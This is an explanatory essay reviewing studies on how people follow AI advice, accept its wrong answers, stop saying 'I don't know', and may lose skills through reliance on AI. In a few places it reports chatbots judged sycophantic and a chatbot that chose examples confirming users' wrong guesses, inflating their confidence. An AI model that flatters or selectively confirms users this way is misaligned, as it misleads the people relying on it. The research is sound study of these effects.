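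The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues supports this account, since nearly everyone who had talked to the AI recognised it as an AI, and they still followed it more. But in the survey they also rated the AI as more reliable and more likeable than the human advisers, so the experiment doesn't show people following AI while saying they trust it less. The lower ratings for AI come from label experiments with other participants and tasks, so evidence for the full pattern comes only from combining separate studies.

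Some evidence from within single experiments suggests that what people say about AI can differ from what they do. In research by Colombatto and colleagues, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they followed its advice no more often, and perhaps slightly less.

People can trust an AI adviser more than a human one without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbot shared more facts and justified its recommendations more often, but donations did not differ between the groups.

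One reason donations to Save the Children rose may be that the AI in that study was trying to raise them. Maier and colleagues tested advice, which can help someone think through a decision without pushing them in one direction. How much to give also depends partly on values, so a person may find an adviser's facts convincing without wanting to give more. The physics and probability questions had correct answers that most participants didn't know, so a well-informed adviser had much more room to change their minds.

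## Do people accept AI answers that are wrong?

People often accept wrong answers from AI, even on questions they could have answered correctly alone. It is harder to show that they are at fault, because anyone who follows a source that is usually right will accept some wrong answers and may still do better than they would on their own. In the 100-question example, accepting every suggestion unread would have given the highest score.

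### When following the AI is the better policy

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Generalist physicians who could look things up diagnosed 36% correctly. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

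A physician who adopted the system's answer on 100 of the hard cases would accept all 17 of its wrong diagnoses, an overreliance rate of 100%, but would also get 47 more cases right than by working alone. Rejecting some answers would help only if the physician could tell which ones were wrong. If the two made their mistakes independently, only the system would be right on about 53 of the 100 cases and only the physician on about 6, so when just one of them was right, it would be the system about nine times out of ten.

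The comparison somewhat favors the system. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that the study left out the specialists or teams of doctors who would normally handle such cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation can't show whether patients would do better, and that a hospital study is planned. But the general argument doesn't depend on medicine. If a source is more accurate than you are on some kind of question, and you can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, you should follow it.

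That argument doesn't apply to people who give up an answer they had good reason to believe, who could have found the error with a few seconds' arithmetic, or who are better at the question than the AI. These cases are hard to spot in everyday use, because people who follow a good system mostly get good results. Researchers therefore have to control the AI's accuracy and compare people who receive wrong answers with people who have no AI. This comparison measures how much worse people do when they use an AI that is wrong. It doesn't show whether participants were unreasonable to accept the wrong answers, since they didn't know the researchers had arranged the errors.

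### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,372 people. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it.

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Participants could check an answer like this without special knowledge, unlike the man with the blood thinner.

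Some participants had a chatbot, GPT-4o, beside each question, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half the questions and the tempting wrong one on the rest, with a short explanation each time. The table shows how often people answered correctly. The middle and last columns include questions on which they never opened the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
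|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could use the chatbot, and they did so on slightly more than half the questions. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

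The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because the wrong answer it gave was the one people tend to reach unaided. Someone who worked out "10 cents", asked the chatbot and found that it agreed would count as having surrendered. A better measure is the fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 per 100 questions. If the whole fall came from questions on which people consulted the chatbot, they lost about 27 correct answers per 100 of those questions.

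Even so, people did better with this chatbot than without it. Averaging the two chatbot columns gives 51%, against 46% for people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong half the time. The break-even point follows from the same figures, where *a* is the share of questions the chatbot gets right:

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) = 45.8, so *a* = 0.36

A chatbot that was right more than 36% of the time would have raised participants' scores, if they used it the same way whatever its accuracy. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Participants could still have done better by checking the chatbot's answers, and not doing so was a failing because the questions needed only simple arithmetic.

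Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 and those without it at 65.3. Confidence was not detectably lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Shaw and Nave interpret low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) among participants using a faulty chatbot as a sign that people stopped deliberating. But the CRT may be an imperfect measure of deliberation. Levy (2022) argues in *What does the CRT measure?* that people may do badly on it through rational processes.

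### Time limits, money and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one question, and nearly half of them had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit cut accuracy with the chatbot from 52% to 39%, partly because an unanswered question counted as wrong. But people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, hurried people seemed somewhat more prone to surrender. The time limit had a clearer effect on people who rejected a wrong answer, who more often failed to find the right one.

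In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents for each right answer, with entry to a $20 lottery, and were told immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, payment and feedback also helped people when they had no chatbot. Without it, the paid group got 64.2% right, about 19 points more than when the chatbot gave wrong advice. In the unpaid group the gap was about 12 points. The difference between those gaps could be chance, but nothing suggests that payment and feedback made wrong advice less harmful. Shaw and Nave gave the two together, so we can't separate their effects. Feedback alone might have been enough to make people wary, as it was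 for the students whom Jones and colleagues paired with a consistently wrong adviser.

### Who still says "I don't know"?

Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people decline to answer when they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline when they can ask an AI. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up.

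In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment showed people one of three recorded replies to each question, chosen at random. They answered "I don't know" or left the answer blank 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it.

The third experiment also asked people how confident they were. These are the results for participants who received no payment for accuracy:

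| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 10% |
| "I don't know" | 17% | 1% |
| Wrong | 55% | 89% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 |

Wrong answers rose by about 34 per 100 questions. Roughly 16 of the extra wrong answers replaced an "I don't know" and 18 replaced a right answer. Some participants who would have remembered the red and white uniform must therefore have written "blue" or "yellow" because the AI did.

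People may have copied almost all of the AI's replies. By the researchers' list of acceptable answers, one or two of the 18 recorded replies were right, including one that called the turtle in the animated film *Momo* green. Someone who copied every reply would have scored between 6% and 11%, and without payment, participants with AI scored between 7% and 11% in the three experiments that report accuracy.

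Confidence rose partly because "I don't know" answers disappeared, and those presumably had low confidence ratings. But even if everyone who declined to answer had rated their confidence at zero, the other answers in the group without AI would have averaged only about 36.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was unreliable. But participants didn't know that, and nobody told them when they were wrong. People who look up a uniform in a film encyclopaedia also stop saying "I don't know", and this isn't considered a problem. The experiments had no group with an accurate AI, a search engine or a human adviser, so they can't show how much of the fall is specific to AI or to bad advice. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the fall would be as steep with an AI that is usually right.

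### What payment changed

In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Answering was therefore worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the fourth and fifth experiments, people saw a reminder of the payment at every question. The fifth also displayed the AI's reply automatically, much as a search engine puts an AI summary above its results.

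| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3: "I don't know" | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Experiment 3: right | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Experiment 4: "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Experiment 4: right | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Experiment 5: "I don't know" | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Experiment 5: right | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Payment helped people with AI in every experiment, but they remained far less accurate than people without it. Where participants could choose whether to consult the AI, those who were paid did so less often, on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment. They still answered much too often. At the rates in the table, paid participants with AI in the fourth experiment would have lost about 6 cents per question on average, and those without it about half a cent.

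Before collecting data, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often but that AI would weaken this effect. They did not find this weakening in any of the three experiments. In Experiment 4, for example, payment added 9 points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

They conclude that AI and payment acted largely independently, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Given the published margin of error in the fourth experiment, AI could have reduced the effect of payment by up to 11 points or increased it by up to 5. The answer also depends on whether one measures changes in points or in proportion to the starting rate. A rise from 2% to 8% is smaller in points than a rise from 32% to 41%, but it is a fourfold increase.

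### Wrong beliefs from true examples

A chatbot can make someone surer of a wrong idea without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this on 557 people using the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them another set of numbers and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, so a natural first guess, that the numbers go up by 2, is too narrow.

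The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples. In the default condition, they told it to run the game but not which examples to give.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

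People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot. Most still failed, but they had rightly become much less sure of themselves. More of them also left before giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guess), but too few to explain the 57-point fall in confidence.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot was equivalent to the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. That is reasonable for confidence, but for discovery they counted any difference under about 12 percentage points as equivalent, which is generous when the two rates are 6% and 8%. The evidence that the default chatbot hindered discovery compared with random examples is much stronger. However, no group worked without a chatbot, and participants couldn't propose their own numbers to test, as Wason's participants could.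 People working alone might have done no better than those with the default chatbot.

Batista and Griffiths use probability theory to show how this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly well. When a new example arrives, a person should update like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the example if the guess is right ÷ chance if the other rule is right)

Suppose someone gives "up by 2" a 60% chance and "any even numbers" 40%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Every example will go up by 2 if the first rule is right, but perhaps one in ten will if the second is. When the chatbot shows 8-10-12, the odds in favor of "up by 2" rise to 15 to 1, or 94%. A second example of the same kind raises them to 150 to 1, or more than 99%.

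The arithmetic is correct for examples drawn at random. But this chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fitted the guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true, so the example should not have changed the odds. A single random set, such as 4-20-8, would have ruled out "up by 2". The person is wrong only about how the chatbot chose its examples, and the conversation may not reveal that.

### Was it the wording?

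None of these experiments varied how articulate the AI was. Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative and so examine it less. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower the point at which people feel they know enough to reply. Both ideas are plausible, but all the advice was in fluent prose, so neither team could compare it with clumsy advice. Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that people may simply trust AI, or that having any answer to hand may make it feel easier to commit to one.

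Some evidence suggests that people would have accepted many of the wrong answers even without the fluent prose. In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people often switched to an answer attributed to ChatGPT that came with no explanation. Batista and Griffiths also tested a fifth chatbot, which praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about its examples. Of the participants who used it, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the default rate, though that difference could be due to chance. There is therefore no sign that the praise made the rule harder to find.

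The recorded film replies could provide a rough test of whether detail makes people more likely to adopt an answer. One reply simply stated that a character has a pet falcon and appears with it in several scenes. Another called the turtle grey and cited the original novel in support. Because the researchers showed replies at random, they could compare how often people adopted the plain and elaborate ones. But the replies also differ in plausibility, so a better experiment would give some people a wrong answer as a single word and others the same answer as a confident paragraph, then count how many in each group still said "I don't know".

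### Do the experiments exaggerate the problem?

Unfamiliar film trivia probably makes people lean on AI more than familiar subjects do. The average confidence of 30 without AI suggests that most participants were close to guessing. But Shaw and Nave found substantial losses on questions that anyone could check with arithmetic, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. The man with the blood thinner is more like the film participants than the arithmetic ones, since he asked because he didn't know. But he has a good alternative, such as a pharmacist, which the participants mostly lacked. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether theirs did.

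Stakes matter too. Marcoccia and colleagues offered a basic payment of 30 pence, which gives people little reason to spend time on a doubtful answer. Ten cents a question was enough to make people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, so larger sums or a risk to health might have a larger effect. But motivation helps only people who have some way of checking the answer.

The choice of model exaggerates the problem most. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to make its mistakes, and Step 3.5 Flash was wrong on nearly every film question. In July 2026 Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same six questions. All three wrongly answered the question about the car one character drives, but about 13 of their 18 replies (72%) match the list of acceptable answers. Participants' average confidence of 76 would have been about right for these models.

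People may catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves. Suppose a weak model gives 40 wrong answers per 100 and people accept 60% of them, or 24. A stronger model gives only 10, but people have learned to rely on it and accept 90% of those, or 9. They are much better off with the stronger model, but less likely to notice any particular mistake. Jones and colleagues found this kind of increase in acceptance among students who had seen a chatbot proved right four times.

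## Does using AI weaken critical thinking?

People seem to do less of some kinds of thinking while they use AI, which researchers can study by observing or questioning them as they work. In randomised trials, people have also done worse at the same kind of task when tested without AI straight afterwards. Researchers don't yet know whether AI use weakens a person's general ability to think critically. That is a stronger claim than the other two, and supporting it would require a broader test after months or years of use, and a comparison with similar people who used AI less.

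Researchers also disagree about what critical thinking is. Some include any deliberate mental work, from recalling facts to judging an argument, while others mean being willing to consider other views and habitually questioning evidence. Most of the trials measured narrower skills, such as solving fraction problems or spotting fake news.

### Do people think less while using AI?

In the experiments on arithmetic puzzles and film trivia, people with a chatbot often adopted its wrong answers and almost stopped saying "I don't know". Researchers had set those tasks, but *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about ordinary work. It covered 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, and 936 of these examples were usable. Participants said they had thought critically in 59%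 of them. Participants also compared the effort that six kinds of thinking took with and without AI.

| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 4% |
| Combining ideas | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating quality | 55% | 16% |

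Evaluation is probably the closest of the six to what most people mean by critical thinking, and AI saved effort on it least often. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from doing the work to overseeing it. For example, one teacher asked for a picture about hand washing, noticed that it had no soap dispensers and rewrote the request. The teacher still had to think about what the picture needed to show, even though the AI drew it.

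People who put less effort into a task aren't always thinking less. Lee and colleagues list four possibilities: people may think as much as before but with support, hand the thinking to the AI, think less overall, or confuse the effort of the whole task with the effort of thinking critically. Someone who uses a calculator for a tax return puts in less effort, but may be just as careful about which expenses to claim.

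Participants who were more confident that the AI could do a particular task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, equivalent to a fall from roughly 59% to 42%. Participants who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report it. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included confidence about the task. The link between confidence in the AI and less critical thinking is consistent with trust reducing scrutiny, but it could also reflect sensible behaviour, since people may be confident in AI on easy tasks where little can go wrong. Asked why they had not thought critically, 55 participants said the task was trivial and 44 said they had no time, including one who worked in sales and had a daily quota to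 meet.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, asked 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their habits in coursework. The students rated their agreement with statements about how far they trusted and used AI, how often they reflected on their own understanding, how much they needed to know why something works, and how critically they thought. The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, which represents the supposed causes and effects as arrows and estimates a strength for each:

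| Arrow | Strength |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI → routine use | 0.64 |
| Routine use → reflection | −0.66 |
| Routine use → need for understanding | −0.21 |
| Routine use → critical thinking | −0.41 |

The units are standard deviations, so a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average is predicted to be at about the 25th percentile for reflection and the 34th for critical thinking. Students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers were more prone to this pattern, and previous experience with AI did not seem to protect against it.

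### Why surveys can't settle the cause

Researchers draw the arrows in such a model from their theory, and the software estimates how strong each one is. A model in which students who dislike reflecting turn to AI could fit the same answers about as well. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they report associations, not causes, although their abstract refers to the "effects" of AI use.

A gap can also appear when AI has no effect. Suppose 50 curious students each score 80 on a test of critical thinking and 50 less curious ones each score 60. Ten of the curious students use AI heavily, as do 40 of the others, and AI changes nobody's score. The heavy users average 64 and the light users 76. A researcher who didn't measure curiosity might blame AI for the 12-point difference.

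Self-reports are also difficult to interpret because they depend on people noticing their own thinking and judging it fairly. A worker who reads a draft closely and decides to change nothing may not count that as critical thinking. A student who relies on AI may give low ratings out of guilt, or high ones because polished homework makes them feel they understand the material. Choudhuri and colleagues used established questionnaires and checked that the answers were consistent. This makes the ratings more reliable as descriptions of how students see themselves, but they still don't show how well the students think.

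### Brain activity during essay writing

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, tried to observe mental effort directly. They had 54 people write essays in three sessions, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. They recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and calculated how strongly the signals at different electrodes were linked. These links were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest among people writing unaided. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later.

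The last result is unsurprising, since people struggle to quote sentences they didn't write. It suggests ChatGPT users engaged less with the wording of their essays, but they may still have understood the argument. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) that the researchers also asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers. The search-engine group quoted about as well as the people without tools, which counts against the idea that all outside help impairs thinking.

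Stanković and colleagues also argue that the experiment had too few participants. They calculate that it would need about 159 for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the more usual, less strict standard of 80% would require about 100. The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 separate statistical tests. If there were no real differences and nobody corrected for the number of tests, about 50 of them would look significant by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues did apply a correction, but their critics could not tell how consistently. The results were also mixed, since in one frequency band the critics counted more significant links in the ChatGPT group than in the unaided group.

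Even if the statistics were perfect, weaker links between brain regions could reflect a change of strategy, a shift of attention or lower motivation rather than worse thinking. Choosing between ready-made paragraphs is a different task from composing your own, so we should expect some difference in brain activity.

Only the fourth session tested what happened afterwards. Eighteen participants returned, and those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it. They showed weaker links in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement. But everyone was writing on a familiar topic, and no group kept its original tool for comparison. The former ChatGPT users also hadn't practised writing unaided in the earlier sessions. On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers ask readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary and note that all participants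 came from a few neighbouring universities. The experiment gives some support to the first claim and very little to the second.

### Do people do worse afterwards?

Randomised trials avoid the problem with the curious students, because chance decides who gets the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three such trials and analysed results from 1,058. Two trials used fraction problems and the third used reading passages from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance test. In each trial, one group had an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then had to continue without it, while a control group never had one.

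The reading trial shows how this worked. After a simple opening question, 85 people answered five questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then three more without it. The 83 people in the control group had a sidebar of general test-taking tips, which also disappeared before the last three questions. This was a sensible precaution, because losing any kind of help might have unsettled people. Everyone could skip a question, and the researchers counted answers given in under five seconds as skips. On the last three questions, the groups did as follows:

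| | Had used AI | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 76% | 89% |
| Skipped | 8% | 1% |
| Answered wrongly | about 16% | about 10% |

The AI group solved fewer questions than the control group. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations, with a wide plausible range of 0.11 to 0.73, and would put the average AI user at about the 34th percentile of the control group. Skipped questions account for about half of the 13-point gap. Of the questions they attempted, the AI group solved about 83% and the control group about 90%.

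So the trial partly measured people's willingness to try. Participants earned $3.40 for taking part, and someone who had just watched GPT-5 answer five questions might reasonably have found the next three tedious. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do.

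The effect on persistence was less consistent than the paper's title implies. In the largest trial, on fractions, the AI group as a whole did not skip significantly more questions than the control group. Liu and colleagues then divided the AI users by how they had used the AI. Those who asked for answers did worse on the final test than every other group, and worse than on their own pretest. Their skip rate rose by 11 percentage points between the two tests, compared with 6 points in the control group and 4 points among people who asked for hints. The difference from the control group narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference from the hint group narrowly reached it.

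However, participants chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints. People who wanted to finish quickly may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to give up later. The pretest helps account for differences in skill at the start, but not for any loss of interest during the session.

Practice could also explain some of the control group's advantage, because that group had just worked through the earlier problems alone. AI users might then do worse than the control group without having lost any ability. This may make little practical difference to a pupil, since missing practice is still a loss, but "AI prevented some learning" is a weaker claim than "AI damaged an existing skill". Those who asked for answers did worse than they had on the pretest, which fits the stronger claim better, provided the later problems were no harder.

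Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI. The trials therefore provide good evidence of an immediate fall in performance, but they don't show whether it lasts for hours or days.

### A school experiment with two tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils learning mathematics. It took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions designed to protect learning.

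| Compared with the control group | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in practice, with AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Marks afterwards, without AI | 17% lower | Little or no harm |

These percentages are relative. If the control group had averaged 50 out of 100 in the later test, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 42. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the unrestricted tutor as a "crutch".

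Practice marks made both tutors look very successful, but those marks were a poor guide to what pupils had learned. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group during practice but had no comparable advantage once they worked alone.

The experiment is more realistic than a short online trial because the pupils were learning material from their own curriculum. But it tested whether they had learned particular mathematics, and a pupil can miss a lesson on trigonometry without becoming a worse thinker in general. Two studies that Choudhuri and colleagues summarise also tested learning of particular material. Barcaui found that undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on assessments weeks later, so the harm to learning can outlast the session. Kreijkes and colleagues found that secondary pupils who relied on AI-written notes remembered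 less than those who made their own.

### Learning to spot fake news

Judging whether a news story is real is closer to critical thinking than doing fractions is. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) studied this skill in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four headlines with pictures, half of them fabricated, then discussed the same items with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone. The researchers used GPT-4o with web search and told it to persuade people of the right answer. Before the study, they removed the six items it got wrong, so participants had good reason to believe it.

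Discussing items with an AI raised participants' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, and those who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. But participants didn't become better at judging new items alone. Their unaided accuracy immediately after the chats was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and almost all of the drop was on fabricated stories.

Rani and colleagues describe this in their abstract as possible damage to long-term ability. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, is a better test of lasting ability. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4, with a plausible range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the difference could have been chance. The researchers say that the steeper fall after the chats may reflect short-term dependency or fatigue, and that people seemed to recover between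 sessions.

The study also had no group that did the same task without AI. People might have got worse by their third 40-minute session anyway, because they were bored or no longer took the task seriously. Only 67 of the 105 recruits were in the final analysis, and the study used only 49 news items. It shows fairly well that people didn't gain a lasting skill from these conversations, but it doesn't show that the conversations weakened a skill they already had.

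Some participants thought they had learned from the AI. One complained in week 0 that it gave no sources, but by week 4 said it had taught them to compare several sources. The researchers counted 18 people whose confidence in the AI grew in this way. The advice was sound, but someone may be able to repeat it without applying it to the next headline they read.

In an exploratory analysis, people tended to do better afterwards on fabricated stories when the chatbot had asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). This fits the school experiment, where the form of the help also mattered. But the analysis covered many conversational tactics, and the chatbot chose which ones to use during the conversation, so later trials need to test whether guiding questions help.

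### Does general ability decline?

People often cite Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) as evidence that AI is eroding critical thinking. Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more tended to score lower on measures of critical thinking and to hand more of their mental work to technology. Liu and colleagues class this research as correlational, so, like the student survey, it can't show that AI use caused the lower scores. Better critical thinkers may be more selective about when to use AI, and age or education may affect both use and scores. The study also measured people only once, so it can't show whether anyone's ability changed.

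The longest record comes from an adaptive tutor, a program that chooses exercises to suit each student. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with the tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on such material in supervised tests, where it is hard to use AI. Other changes in schools and students over those ten years may also have contributed, and a lasting gap in what students remember from a course doesn't show a general decline in reasoning.

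Experienced professionals may also lose skills they already have. Rani and colleagues cite work by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who found that doctors detected fewer growths in colonoscopies performed without AI after their clinics had started using an AI detection tool. This finding is closer to the strong claim than any result from a ten-minute trial, because the doctors already had the skill. But the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could have contributed, and it covered only one visual skill.

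The phrase "cognitive debt" makes this evidence seem more unified than it is. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the metaphor to Cunningham, a programmer who in 1992 compared releasing immature code to borrowing money. Kosmyna and colleagues applied it to people's reduced mental engagement when writing with AI. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who delegate more become less able to work alone and so delegate again. Storey uses the phrase for a software team that no longer understands its own program, which can happen even if every member reasons as well as ever.

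The third claim is a reasonable worry, but there is no good evidence for it yet. Chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022, so researchers have had little time for long-term studies. A convincing study would encourage a randomly chosen group to use AI less over a long period, and would test all participants' reasoning on unfamiliar subjects, without AI, before and after.

### Studies that find learning gains

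AI can also help people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people working on algebra or statistics to get hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints (*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*). Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints.

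"Equivalent" is too strong for that second result. The experiment divided participants among three conditions and four subjects, with about 23 people in each combination, so it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The hints were also fixed parts of a lesson, and the Turkish experiment showed that pupils are in a different position when they can ask a chatbot for the whole solution.

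Other positive results have similar limits. *In Situ Analysis of Electrodermal Activity from Students* reports that students who learned from a language model had higher quiz scores than those who read a prepared text. The researchers also used skin measurements to argue that the model reduced mental load, but those differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, AI mentoring helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning, but rules stopped the AI from supplying answers.

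Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have generally reported that students learn more with generative AI. One of the newer ones, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that the effect did not differ significantly by discipline, course length, type of task or model version. But a pooled average depends on what the original researchers measured. A meta-analysis could count the GPT Base result from the Turkish experiment as a 48% gain, using the practice marks, or as a 17% loss, using the later test, and only the later test measures learning.

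The lack of significant differences between subgroups is also weak evidence that they are alike. If only a few experiments lasted a whole term, for example, a pooled analysis might not detect a harm that builds up slowly.

### When handing over the work makes sense

People have always used tools to save mental effort, a practice called cognitive offloading. Writing a shopping list is one example. Lee and colleagues note that Socrates objected to writing and that arithmetic teachers objected to calculators. They also describe the evidence that search engines harm memory as largely inconclusive. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, Gesnot (2025) describes the usual case for AI, that it can take over routine work and leave people more time for creative or strategic thinking.

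This is plausible for a skill that someone already has or will never need. The man with the blood thinner loses nothing by leaving pharmacology to others, as long as the source is reliable. A person can also use AI to improve a skill. One worker in the survey by Lee and colleagues studied each correction ChatGPT made to an important email, and said later emails needed fewer corrections.

The case is weaker for beginners. Liu and colleagues argue that although a calculator can do fractions, pupils who never master them will struggle with algebra. In an earlier study, Choudhuri and colleagues found that software students benefited when they tried alone first, then used AI to clarify an idea or get past an obstacle. Students who turned to it too early, without the groundwork, had difficulty.

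Offloading can also weaken the skills of experts whose job is to catch rare mistakes. In the 1980s Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that when a machine handles the routine cases, the operator gets less practice but must still deal with the hard ones. A lawyer who lets AI draft every ordinary contract may be less prepared for an unusual clause that needs judgment. Whether the time saved makes up for this depends on how the lawyer spends it. The trials by Liu and Bastani measured what people lost on the task they had handed over, but not what they might have gained elsewhere.

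### Is it the wording or the ready-made answer?

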